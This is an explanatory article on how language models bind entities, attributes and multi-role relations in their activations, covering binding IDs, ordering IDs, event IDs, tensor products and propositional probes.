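# How language models bind entities with several attributes and relations with three or more roles

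## How language models link an entity to an attribute

In research on language models, binding means representing which items in a text belong together. Suppose a text states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and that Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. A model asked for Bob's city should answer Bangkok. To do so, it has to link Alice to France and Bob to Thailand, because the same words would occur in the text if the countries were swapped. Psychologists study the same problem in people, who have to see which colour goes with which shape.

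The example comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* Alice and Bob are entities, the things the text describes, and the countries are attributes, the values it assigns to them. A model can store the fact that Paris is the capital of France in its weights, the numbers that training fixes. But the pairing of this Alice with her country exists only in the text, so the model has to work it out while processing the text and hold it in its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each word and layer. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models do this by attaching matching labels to an entity and its attribute. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, connected the labels to the order in which items appear.

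### The parts of a transformer that matter for binding

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer reads from a running vector at each token, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, so different information can occupy different directions, or subspaces, of the same vector. It is therefore at least plausible that one vector could hold a name and a label as a plain sum.

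Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a query vector q from the token it is working on, and a key vector k and a value vector v from every token it can look at. It then compares the query with each key and mixes the values accordingly:

weight on token j = softmax(q · kⱼ)

result = sum over j of (weight on token j × vⱼ)

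The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. When one key matches the query far better than the others, the head in effect copies the value from that token. It then adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream of the current token.

An attention head reads only from the current position and earlier ones (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). When the model processes "Alice", the word "France" has not yet appeared, so the activations at "Alice" cannot contain the country, but they can contain a label. The model can put a matching label on "France" a few tokens later, and a head can search for the match when it processes the question.

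### Decodable information and used information

To find out what activations contain, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact about the text from them. If the probe predicts well, the fact is decodable, but the model's later layers may not use it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a wave of probing work between 2016 and 2019 that produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain. They stress that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from it.

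To show that a model uses information in its activations, an experimenter must change the activations and observe the answer. The standard method is an interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines using a base input and a source input. The model runs on the base input while the experimenter sets some internal variables to the values they would take on the source input. Feng and Steinhardt use the following procedure for the two-person text.

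1. Run the model on the base text (Alice and France, Bob and Thailand) and keep its activations.
2. Run it on a source text with other people and countries, say Carol and Japan, Dan and Italy.
3. Overwrite the activations at "France" with those from "Japan", and leave all others as they were.
4. Ask about each person.

If the model now places Alice in Tokyo and still places Bob in Bangkok, the activations at "France" carried the country it reports for Alice. Feng and Steinhardt also keep the activations at later words of the base text fixed at their original values. Otherwise the new vector at "France" could change how the model processes "Bob", and the test would no longer isolate that vector's effect.

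Probes can be accurate where a model doesn't use the information they decode, and inaccurate where it does. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects in images. In the middle layers, probes decoded the count poorly from the patches showing objects, yet copying those patches' activations from another image changed the model's answer. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from the same patches with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying their activations no longer changed the answer.

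In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They broke the activations it reads into thousands of separate features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's output flipped 13 to 27 percent of the model's answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. These experiments did not test binding, but a probe that decodes who lives where may also rely on features that have little effect on the model's answers. This concern extends to propositional probes, which join decoded names and values into statements such as LivesIn(Ann, Laos).

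### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt propose that a model uses abstract binding IDs to link entities to attributes, such as people to countries. In their account, the pairs in a text are numbered from zero, and each pair's ID depends only on its number, not on the person or the country. The activations at the entity encode the entity and the pair's ID, and those at the attribute encode the attribute and the same ID. To answer a question about a person, the model finds the country whose ID matches that person's. Feng and Steinhardt also make the strong claim that nothing else in these activations affects the answer.

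In vector form, the ID is something the model adds. Write c for the vector that represents a word's content, and k for the number of the pair:

activation at entity k = c(entity) + eₖ

activation at attribute k = c(attribute) + aₖ

A binding ID is therefore a pair of vectors, one for the entity and one for the attribute. The vectors e₀ and a₀ can differ, as long as the later layers match them to each other.

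The account predicts that activations factorize, meaning that an experimenter can exchange the content at one place without disturbing the pairing. Copying the activations for "Japan" over those for "France" should give Alice the new country, because Japan was also the first country in its own text and so carries the same a₀. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA-30B, a model from Meta. As predicted, the model linked the first person to the new country and the second person to the same country as before. When they copied the name's activations as well, the model linked the new name to the new country. For the overwritten name, it gave roughly equal probabilities to all the countries.

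If the model matches IDs, its answers also should not depend on where in the text the activations appear to be. The models in these tests encode position inside each attention layer, outside the residual stream, so an experimenter can change an activation's apparent position without changing its content. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names until they had swapped, and the answers hardly changed. When they did the same with the countries, each country gradually gained a little probability as its apparent position moved later, whichever person the question named. They treat this drift as a general bias towards recent tokens and correct for it when scoring answers. That interpretation is reasonable, because a drift that doesn't depend on the question cannot encode which person goes with which country.

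The most direct test changes the IDs themselves. Nobody can observe a₀ or a₁ alone, but their difference is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged over 500 samples the activations of countries in second place and subtracted the average for countries in first place. The countries vary at random, so their content cancels out and a₁ − a₀ remains. They added this difference to the first country and subtracted it from the second:

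| Token | Before | After the attribute swap |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | c(Alice) + e₀ | c(Alice) + e₀ |
| France | c(France) + a₀ | c(France) + a₁ |
| Bob | c(Bob) + e₁ | c(Bob) + e₁ |
| Thailand | c(Thailand) + a₁ | c(Thailand) + a₀ |

Every content vector is where it was. Yet Alice's e₀ now matches the label on Thailand, so the model should place her in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the entity vectors instead should have the same effect, and doing both should cancel out. Feng and Steinhardt scored the answers against the original text:

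| Change to the activations | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap attribute vectors | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap entity vectors | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If the change had merely damaged the model's activations, the model would score about 0.5, because it had two countries to choose from. Scores near zero mean that it consistently gave the other person's city. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher, so the effect depends on the direction of the change and not only on its size.

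The estimate assumes that the model stores the ID roughly linearly. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) uses the same kind of averaged difference and cautions that this method could understate a mechanism that is nonlinear or spread over several subspaces. A successful swap is therefore good evidence for binding vectors, but a failed swap on a harder text would be weaker evidence against them.

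Valid binding IDs seem to fill a continuous region, in which the distance between two IDs determines how well the model can tell two entity-attribute pairs apart. Feng and Steinhardt gave both pairs the same ID, which reduced the model to guessing, and then added new vectors made from weighted sums of known binding vectors. Accuracy recovered whenever the two new IDs were far enough apart, but stayed near 50 percent when they were close together.

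How general is the mechanism? The swaps worked in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and more reliably as models grew. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, have since produced the same reversal in small networks that they trained from scratch on two entity–attribute pairs. The vectors also carry over between kinds of text. With three people and three countries, where guessing gives 0.33, Feng and Steinhardt erased the binding information and restored it with differences measured elsewhere:

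- Differences from the same kind of text gave an accuracy of 0.88.
- Differences from sentences that list both people before both countries gave 0.87, so the ID does not depend on an entity and its attribute sharing a clause.
- Texts about favourite foods gave 0.80 and texts about coloured shapes 0.71.
- Short biographies gave only 0.47. There the attribute is a whole sentence, and a vector for a single token fits it badly.

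The model still uses the altered pairing when it has to reason further. In one task it had to go from a person to a country, then to the country's capital, and then to the favourite colour of whoever lives there. LLaMA-65B scored 0.73 and 0.79 on the two people. Swapping the attribute vectors lowered these scores to 0.25 and 0.28, and swapping the entity vectors as well raised them to 0.71 and 0.77.

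Language models can link even simple pairs without binding IDs. In a multiple-choice task where the text assigned the letters A and C to the options "Positive" and "Negative", the model Tulu-13B stored each letter and its option together in the activations at the end of the option's line. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. Copying those few activations was enough to change almost all the model's answers.

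### Ordering IDs

Dai and colleagues asked what a binding ID consists of. Their texts put seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and then gave the model a sentence to complete, such as "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's name in this last sentence across 1,000 texts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, most clearly layer 8 of Llama2-7B, the boxes' activations lined up along one such direction in the order the text introduced the boxes. Dai and colleagues call the information on this direction the ordering ID. It indicates whether an item came first, second or later among items of its kind.

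They were explicit that a model could encode order there without using it, so they intervened. Their method edits the activation along the direction they had found and takes nothing from another run:

x* = x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here x is the original activation at the box's name, B projects it onto the low-dimensional subspace that encodes order, and Bᵀ maps the result back. The number v is the size of one step, β is the number of steps, and α scales the whole change. In the example, one step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps gave "map" again, and four gave "string", the fifth object in the text. The fourth object, the coat, was never the answer. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values along the direction, so a fixed-size step can fall short of the next range or jump over it. Averaged over many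 texts, each object's score peaked at about the number of steps expected from its place in the order.

Token position usually increases with order, so the direction might have encoded only position. Dai and colleagues separated the two by adding filler such as "I will find out that" at the front, which shifts every token back without changing the order. The coordinate on the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. They also inserted a long run of "ah, ah" after the first pair, so that an interjection occupied the second box's original position. A step along the direction still led to the second object.

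Dai and colleagues' results are compatible with position independence because the two findings concern different stages. Feng and Steinhardt shifted activations that the model had already computed and labelled, and found that apparent position no longer mattered. Dai and colleagues' results concern what such a label contains, and suggest that it is largely the item's place in the order. A model could therefore assign labels by order and later use them to match an entity to its attribute, wherever the two appear.

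However, an ordering ID does not by itself bind an object to a box, because it records the order of items whether or not the text relates them. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes were unrelated, the order of an object and the order of the box beside it still correlated strongly on this direction. The direction can serve for binding in the original texts because the first object is in the first box and the second object is in the second box, and Dai and colleagues note that the two kinds of ID are interchangeable in such a case. They measured activations only in the question, so their results do not explain how the model labels the items when it first processes them.

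Feng and Steinhardt had guessed that some attention heads compare binding vectors. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found heads that fit the guess in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. On texts with nine objects and nine boxes, the part of a head's queries and keys that matches order usually took up two or three dimensions. Swapping those coordinates between the right box and another moved some, but not all, of the head's attention to the wrong box. Models don't rely on order alone. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, reports that retrieval by position becomes less precise in the middle of a text, where other mechanisms take over.

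### One attribute per entity

Almost all the interventions in both founding papers use short artificial texts in which every entity has exactly one attribute, so a model needs only one number per pair. Dai and colleagues also built texts with several objects in one box, but used them only to measure distances between activations, not for interventions.

In an appendix, Feng and Steinhardt also tested statements that join three items, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts" and "Samuel from Italy likes swimming." Swapping either set of binding vectors reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.03 or less, whichever item the question asked for. But one of the three items was always the same in both statements. When both people are from Italy, the name alone determines the hobby, so the task reduces to binding pairs. If the context also included a Carol from Japan with a different hobby, the model would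 have to use name and country together to identify each Carol's hobby.

Ordinary texts often contain more than pairs of one entity and one attribute. Ann may have a country, a job and a favourite food, and a label that marks all three as hers does not distinguish the job from the food. "Ann put tea in the cup" has three roles, which are the places in a relation that items fill, and a model that mixes them up could represent the cup as being in the tea. In "Bob thinks that Ann lives in Laos", a whole statement fills one of the roles. Can binding IDs and ordering IDs, or the probes that researchers build on them, handle more attributes, more roles and statements inside statements?

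## What extra attributes and extra arguments demand

A model's labels can work for entities with several attributes but fail for relations with three arguments (the items that fill a relation's roles). Even labels that handle three arguments can fail when one statement is nested inside another.

### Several attributes of one entity

One shared binding ID is enough when the attributes are of different types. Suppose a text states that Ann lives in Laos, works as a nurse and drinks tea, and the model adds her ID, a₀, to the activations at "Laos", "nurse" and "tea". To answer a question about her job, the model needs an item that carries a₀ and is a job, and only "nurse" meets both conditions. The word's content supplies the type, so the ID only has to identify the person. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) aim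 to decode WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist". The word "nurse" already indicates the predicate WorksAs, so binding has to supply only the name.

Two attributes of the same type break this scheme. One of the texts that Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, use describes Jose, who was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. With one ID per person, the activations would be:

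activation at Austin = c(Austin) + a₀

activation at Berlin = c(Berlin) + a₀

Both cities match a question about where Jose lives, and neither vector indicates which one is his home. An ordering ID would tell the cities apart as the first and second in the text. It would not identify the birthplace, though, because a writer can mention either city first. The model needs a label for the relation as well:

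activation at Berlin = c(Berlin) + a₀ + r(lives in)

The words "living in" come before "Berlin", so the model can label the city "living in" when it processes it. Dai and colleagues found that models do something similar, using a grid of entity and relation indices. But if Ann speaks both Lao and Thai, the model needs no label to separate the two languages, because both are correct answers to the same question.

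### Facts that pairwise links cannot represent

Relations with three arguments allow a harder case. The two texts below differ only in that the second swaps tea and milk throughout.

| Container | Contents in the first text | Contents in the second text |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's cup | tea | milk |
| Ann's box | milk | tea |
| Bob's cup | milk | tea |
| Bob's box | tea | milk |

A system that records only which two items occur together would get the same twelve pairs from both texts: Ann and Bob each have a cup and a box, each of them has tea and milk, and cups and boxes each hold both drinks. But the correct answer to "What is in Ann's cup?" is tea in the first text and milk in the second.

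Giving the links different strengths does not help. Let P(Ann) be the amount by which Ann's links raise the score of tea above that of milk, and let K(cup) be the same amount for the cup's links. To answer all four questions about the first text, the system would need:

P(Ann) + K(cup) > 0

P(Bob) + K(box) > 0

P(Ann) + K(box) < 0

P(Bob) + K(cup) < 0

The first two lines together require the sum of all four amounts to be positive, and the last two together require the same sum to be negative, so no set of strengths can satisfy every line.

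Memory researchers have studied this structure in people for decades. Yim, Dennis and Sloutsky (2012), in *The Role of Attention in Three-way binding in Episodic Memory*, explain it with lists of paired words. In their example the first list contains apple–dog and chair–car, and the question is what went with "apple" in that list. The answer can require more or less binding, depending on the second list:

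| Second list | Links that suffice for the answer "dog" |
|---|---|
| pear–desk, leaf–cup | apple–dog |
| apple–rat, chair–cat | apple–dog and list 1–dog |
| apple–car, chair–dog | one link that joins apple, dog and list 1 |

In a crossed design, items recur in different combinations, so no single item identifies the answer. If list 1 pairs "apple" with "dog" and list 2 contains only new words, the design is uncrossed, and "apple" alone identifies the answer. If list 2 pairs "apple" with "rat", "apple" leads to both "dog" and "rat", but only "dog" is also linked to list 1. If list 2 instead re-pairs the words from list 1, "apple" leads to both "dog" and "car", and list 1 is linked to both as well. Only such a fully crossed design, where links between pairs of items also fail to identify the answer, requires a link between all three items. *Three-Way Bindings in Associative Recognition* (Yim,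 Osth and colleagues, 2017) compares this case to the logical function XOR (exclusive or), whose output depends on whether two inputs differ. In the tea example, changing either the person or the container reverses the answer.

Feng and Steinhardt illustrate three-term binding with four statements about two Carols and two Samuels. The Italian Carol likes arts and the Japanese one hunting, while the Italian Samuel likes swimming and the Japanese one sketching. Even these four statements, two more than their interventions use, do not require a three-way link. Each hobby occurs only once, so a model could answer from the links Carol–arts and Italy–arts. Such pairwise links would not be enough if Carol from Japan liked swimming and Samuel from Japan liked arts. Dai and colleagues likewise tie each value to a single combination of entity and relation, so their texts omit cases such as Berlin being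 one person's home and another's birthplace.

People find fully crossed material harder to learn. In the 2012 experiment, 80 students sorted pictures of cartoon characters by sex, without knowing that the pictures came in fixed triplets. In the uncrossed sequence, they responded faster to the third picture when it fitted the pattern (543 milliseconds on average) than when it did not (577 milliseconds). There was no such advantage in the fully crossed sequence. Yim and colleagues conclude that forming a three-way link takes attention, but acknowledge that interference between the re-paired items could also have contributed.

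### One ID per statement

A transformer has a resource that a store of word pairs lacks, because it computes a separate activation for every occurrence of a word. "Tea" occurs twice in the first text, and its two activations can carry different labels. IDs for people would not be enough, since Ann's tea and Ann's milk would both carry Ann's. But the model could number the statements instead and label every item with the number of its statement:

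| Person | Container | Drink | Statement ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | cup | tea | 0 |
| Ann | box | milk | 1 |
| Bob | cup | milk | 2 |
| Bob | box | tea | 3 |

To find what is in Ann's cup, the model looks for an ID that "Ann" and "cup" share. They share only 0, and the drink with ID 0 is tea. In the swapped text, the same search leads to milk. The scheme replaces one link among three items with three links, each between one item and a statement.

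The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed a similar analysis of action sentences in 1967, as Wellwood (2026), in *Events and Argument Structure*, recounts. "Jones buttered the toast in the kitchen" implies "Jones buttered the toast". If buttering is a relation between the items in the sentence, it has three places in the first sentence and two in the second, and logic alone does not connect the two relations. Davidson treated the buttering itself as an entity, an event that the sentence describes. Later work separated the participants too, so that each has its own link to the event e:

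∃e [Butter(e) & Agent(e, Jones) & Patient(e, toast) & In(e, kitchen)]

This formula means that there is an event e that is a buttering, was done by Jones, affected the toast and took place in the kitchen. Leaving out the last part gives the shorter sentence. No link needs more than two places, however many participants the event has. By analogy, an ID that marks a statement's items as belonging together can be called an event ID.

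Database designers use the same method. The languages of the Semantic Web, a set of standards for data on the web, only allow relations between two items. In *Defining N-ary Relations on the Semantic Web*, Noy and Rector (2006) therefore treat a purchase as an item with its own links to the buyer, the seller, the object, the price and the purpose. If the same person buys the same book twice at the same price, naming each purchase distinguishes the two events. A record that only joined the arguments could not distinguish them, even if it included every argument.

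An event ID does not identify roles. In "Ann introduced Bob to Carol", all three names have the same ID and all three are people, so neither the ID nor the type shows who introduced whom. The model therefore needs a role label on each name, just as it needed a relation label on Austin and Berlin.

A harder problem arises when one word belongs to two statements. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, use the sentence "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", where "food" is the object of both verbs. The model could add two event IDs to one activation, but weighted sums of binding vectors can themselves work as binding IDs, as Feng and Steinhardt found. The sum might therefore resemble the ID of some other statement. Roles make the ambiguity worse. Suppose Ann hires someone in event 0 and someone else hires her in event 1. If the model simply adds the labels at "Ann", the result is:

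c(Ann) + e₀ + e₁ + r(hirer) + r(hired)

The sum would be identical if she were the one hired in event 0 and the hirer in event 1.

Event IDs can represent such facts, but this does not show that a mind or a model uses them. Wellwood notes that linguists of this school analyse "give" as a property of an event, Give(e), whereas psychological experiments suggest that people represent giving as a relation between three participants, Give(x, y, z). Wellwood proposes that both formats exist, at different levels of the mind.

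### Statements inside statements

Treating events as entities also makes it possible for one event to fill a role in another. On an analysis that Wellwood reviews, "Jones saw Mary leave" describes a seeing, e₁, and a leaving, e₂:

∃e₁ [See(e₁) & Agent(e₁, Jones) & ∃e₂ [Leave(e₂) & Agent(e₂, Mary) & Theme(e₁, e₂)]]

The link Theme(e₁, e₂) records that the leaving is what Jones saw. To represent this, a language model needs an ID that marks "Mary" and "leave" as parts of one statement and can also fill a role in the outer statement. If every word had only the ID of its own clause, nothing would connect the clauses.

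When a sentence reports a belief, a model must also keep track of who holds it. Wellwood points out that "Jones saw that Mary left" can be true even if Jones only noticed evidence of her departure. "Bob thinks that Ann lives in Laos" can be true even if Ann lives in Peru. A model that extracts LivesIn(Ann, Laos) and stores it as a plain fact binds the right person to the right country but loses the information that this is Bob's opinion.

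### Combination IDs and tensor products

A model could have one ID for each combination of person and container, instead of one for each statement, and attach it to the drink. Separate IDs for Ann's cup, Ann's box, Bob's cup and Bob's box would solve the tea-and-milk problem, and the model could use the ID for Ann's cup to find what it holds. But ten people and ten containers need 100 IDs, and ten possible places for each container raise that to 1,000. The number of event IDs grows only with the number of statements in the text. Combination IDs also suit only some questions. To answer "Whose cup holds tea?", the model would need a different set of IDs, for combinations of container and drink.

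Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave a general way to build such combinations from vectors. The tensor product v ⊗ w contains every product of one element of v and one element of w. If v has n elements and w has m, the result has n × m, and a third vector with l elements raises this to n × m × l. The first tea-and-milk text then becomes a sum of four products:

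M = Ann ⊗ cup ⊗ tea + Ann ⊗ box ⊗ milk + Bob ⊗ cup ⊗ milk + Bob ⊗ box ⊗ tea

Swapping tea and milk changes this sum, but not the sum of the products of people and drinks alone, which is (Ann + Bob) ⊗ (tea + milk).

To retrieve the contents of Ann's cup, one multiplies M by the vectors for Ann and the cup and adds up the results over their elements. For vectors of length one, this gives:

tea + (cup · box) milk + (Ann · Bob) milk + (Ann · Bob)(cup · box) tea

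If the vectors for the two people are at right angles, and so are the vectors for the two containers, both dot products are zero and only tea remains. If Ann · Bob is 0.3 and cup · box is 0.2, the result is 1.06 tea + 0.5 milk. Tea still has the larger coefficient, but the overlap between the vectors adds some milk. Tensor products also solve the problem of Ann's two roles in the hiring events, because e₀ ⊗ r(hirer) + e₁ ⊗ r(hired) differs from the sum with the roles reversed.

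The number of dimensions in a tensor product grows with each vector it binds. *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (2020) describes a tensor product as assigning one neuron to each combination of features. Vectors with 100 elements need 10,000 numbers for a pair and a million for a triple. Each level of nesting multiplies the size again, so a structure of depth k needs on the order of dᵏ numbers for vectors of dimension d. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) cites an estimate by the psychologist Gary Marcus that five levels of embedding would take about ten million nodes. According to *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience*, this growth is why later researchers made little use of the method.

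Vector symbolic architectures are a family of methods that compress the product into a vector of the original size, using operations such as multiplying two vectors element by element. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) explains that where these methods recover items only approximately, the noise accumulates with depth.

Trained networks might make a similar compromise. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that they implicitly use linearly transformed tensor products. The transformation can shrink the tensor to the size of the network's activations, but it then cannot keep every combination independent. A transformer also needs the full tensor less than a system that must store a whole text in one vector, because it can spread the statements over many tokens. Simple sums of labels are then enough as long as each occurrence of a word belongs to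 only one statement.

### Partial matches in attention

An attention head compares tokens two at a time, so matching three items may be difficult. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) studies this limit with a task called Match3, in which a model must find three numbers in a list that add up to zero modulo a fixed number. Its analysis suggests that standard transformers cannot do this efficiently. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) ran experiments on the task and found that standard attention performed worse than two methods that compare three items at once. *Beyond Pairwise Attention* (2026) adds a three-way comparison alongside ordinary attention.

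But in Match3 the three numbers can be anywhere in the list and nothing marks them as belonging together, while sentences usually keep related words close. The 2023 analysis also shows that compact transformers can find triples within a fixed distance, and it suggests that a language model can join two words first and then add the third. In the tea text, a model could copy information about Ann and the cup to "tea". The key vector at "tea" would then contain both the person and the container, and a query about Ann's cup could match both.

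Other drinks match one of the cues, and these partial matches can add up. Yim and colleagues discuss MINERVA 2, a model of human memory that compares a test item with every stored event, cubes each similarity and adds up the results. The tea text shows why the cubing is needed. Here, the similarity of two statements is the share of their three items that they have in common. "Ann, cup, tea" matches one stored statement completely and the other three in one item each. "Ann, cup, milk" is not in the text but shares two items with each of three stored statements.

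| Power applied to each similarity | Total for "Ann, cup, tea" | Total for "Ann, cup, milk" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 0.89 |

Only the third power separates the true statement from the false one. With lower powers, three near matches add up to the same total as one full match and three weak ones.

People's errors fit this pattern. In the 2017 experiment, 43 students watched videos of a man and a woman saying word pairs, and then judged whether the same speaker had said the same pair earlier. When the researchers swapped the speakers, students wrongly accepted 40 percent of the pairs from the fully crossed lists, compared with 23 to 25 percent of pairs from the other lists. They still distinguished old videos from swapped ones better than chance in every condition.

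In attention, the softmax favours full matches because it turns added scores into multiplied weights. Suppose each matching cue adds s to the score, a mismatch adds nothing, and there are m cues with two possible values each. If the text contains one item for every combination of values, the weight on the right item is:

e^(ms) / (1 + e^s)^m = (e^s / (1 + e^s))^m

At s = 2, this gives about 0.88 for one cue, 0.78 for two and 0.68 for three. The tea text has two cues. The drinks in Ann's box and Bob's cup each match one cue and get a weight of about 0.105. Both are milk, so that wrong answer gets 0.21 in total. If the two containers held different drinks, no wrong answer would get more than half of that. A fully crossed text therefore concentrates the interference on one wrong answer.

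The loss is larger if the head has to divide a fixed total score among the cues. With a total of 6, the weight on the right item falls from 0.998 for one cue to 0.91 for two and 0.68 for three. A head that can produce higher scores can compensate. To put 95 percent of its weight on the right item, it needs an s of about 2.9 for one cue, 3.7 for two and 4.1 for three. These figures are only illustrative, because the scores are arbitrary and real models combine many heads over many layers. Only experiments can show how accuracy changes with arity.

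## Reading out three facts about each of two people

If a model labels each of Carol's attributes with her ID, a researcher who can compare the labels should be able to list those attributes without asking the model any questions. Feng and colleagues built such a readout from components they called propositional probes. They tested it on texts about two people who each have a country, a job and a favourite food, so a correct readout consists of six statements, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy) and WorksAs(Samuel, cleaner). They hope such probes could help people monitor models whose answers do not reflect their input.

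Feng and colleagues drew the facts at random from lists of 60 first names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 jobs. These lists allow 4,260 different statements, far too many to train a separate probe for each. They put each set of six facts into three forms:

- Templates state the two countries, then the two foods, then the two jobs, in short sentences with fixed wording.
- Stories are one-paragraph texts that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from the same facts.
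- Translations are Spanish versions of the stories, also by GPT-3.5-turbo.

They trained the probes only on templates but used some stories and translations to set detection thresholds. The model was Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 that follows instructions. It has 40 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions.

### From activations to statements

Each of the four domains (names, countries, foods and jobs) has its own probe. To make the country probe, Feng and colleagues averaged the activations for each country at layer 20 and subtracted the average over all countries. This gives one vector per country, which points towards what distinguishes that country from the others. The probe takes the dot product of each vector with the activation at a token and returns the country with the highest result, or no country if every result is below the threshold. The four probes use 131 vectors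 in total.

A lookup procedure then joins the detected items:

1. Run the name probe on every token and collect the names.
2. Run the other three probes and collect the countries, foods and jobs.
3. Compare each value's activation with the activation at each name, and pick the most similar name.
4. Output a statement that joins the two, with the predicate that belongs to the value's domain.

The similarity in step 3 has to reflect binding and ignore content, since "Carol" and "Italy" have little content in common. Feng and colleagues define it as:

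d(Zₛ, Zₜ) = Zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ Zₜ

Here Zₛ and Zₜ are the two activations at layer 15. The matrix U keeps only the 50 directions of the binding subspace, and S² gives more weight to the directions that affect binding most. The procedure assigns each value separately, so it can give both countries to Carol and none to Samuel.

### Finding the binding subspace

Feng and Steinhardt's averaging method gives the difference between two people's binding vectors. This difference is enough to swap their attributes, but not to tell whether the label at "Carol" matches the label at "Italy". Feng and colleagues therefore assume there is a matrix H that compares the two kinds of label. In the earlier notation, eⱼᵀ H aₖ should be large when j = k and small otherwise.

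To find H, Feng and colleagues measure which changes to the activations make the model bind a name to a country. They start with a text about two people and two countries. Fitting H to activations from texts with known pairs would capture only the binding vectors that occur in those texts.

1. They erase the binding by moving both names' binding vectors to their midpoint, and both countries' vectors to theirs. The model can then only guess, so the correct country gets a probability of about 0.5.
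2. They add a vector x to the first name and subtract it from the second. They add another vector y to the first country and subtract it from the second.
3. They ask where each person lives and average the probabilities of the two correct answers. Call this average F(x, y).

If x and y match, the first name is bound to the first country again and F rises above 0.5. If only one of them changes sign, the first name matches the second country and F falls below 0.5. For small changes, a simple formula has both properties:

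F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀHy

Differentiating F once with respect to x and once with respect to y leaves H, a matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, which gives the method its name. A singular value decomposition, H = USVᵀ, splits H into pairs of directions, one for names and one for attributes, and ranks the pairs by their effect on F.

Feng and colleagues computed H from names and countries only, using 20 texts. The foods and jobs therefore test whether the subspace also works for attributes that weren't used to find it. If each kind of attribute had its own binding directions, the readout would work for countries but fail for foods and jobs.

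### Why exact match falls faster than the Jaccard index

Feng and colleagues compared the probes with direct questions to the model, such as what John's occupation is. They report two scores. Exact match is the share of texts for which the readout contains all six correct statements and no others. The Jaccard index is the number of statements that appear in both the readout and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either.

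| Texts | Exact match, probes | Exact match, questions | Jaccard, probes | Jaccard, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Translations | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Exact match is lower than the Jaccard index because it counts a whole text as a failure if the readout contains a single error. If a readout has five statements right and assigns the sixth value to the wrong person, it and the correct list share five statements out of seven, for a Jaccard index of 0.71. If each statement had an independent 90 percent chance of being right, all six would be right 53 percent of the time, and at 80 percent, 26 percent of the time. These figures are close to the exact-match scores for stories and translations, so the low scores are compatible with a readout that gets most individual facts right. Among the stories that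 fail, the average Jaccard index works out at 0.78, or roughly one wrong or missing statement per text.

Many of these errors occur before binding, because the readout cannot bind a value that the domain probes miss. The table below shows how often each probe found exactly the right set of values. Its last two columns compare the product of the four scores with the exact match of the full readout.

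| Texts | Names | Countries | Foods | Jobs | Product | Full readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Translations | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

If the four probes made their errors independently, the product would be the maximum exact match, even with perfect binding. Detection would then account for most of the loss in both sets, and the food probe would be the weakest part. But a text that is hard for one probe may be hard for all of them. If their errors coincided completely, the maximum would be 0.85 for stories and 0.58 for translations, and binding would account for much more of the loss.

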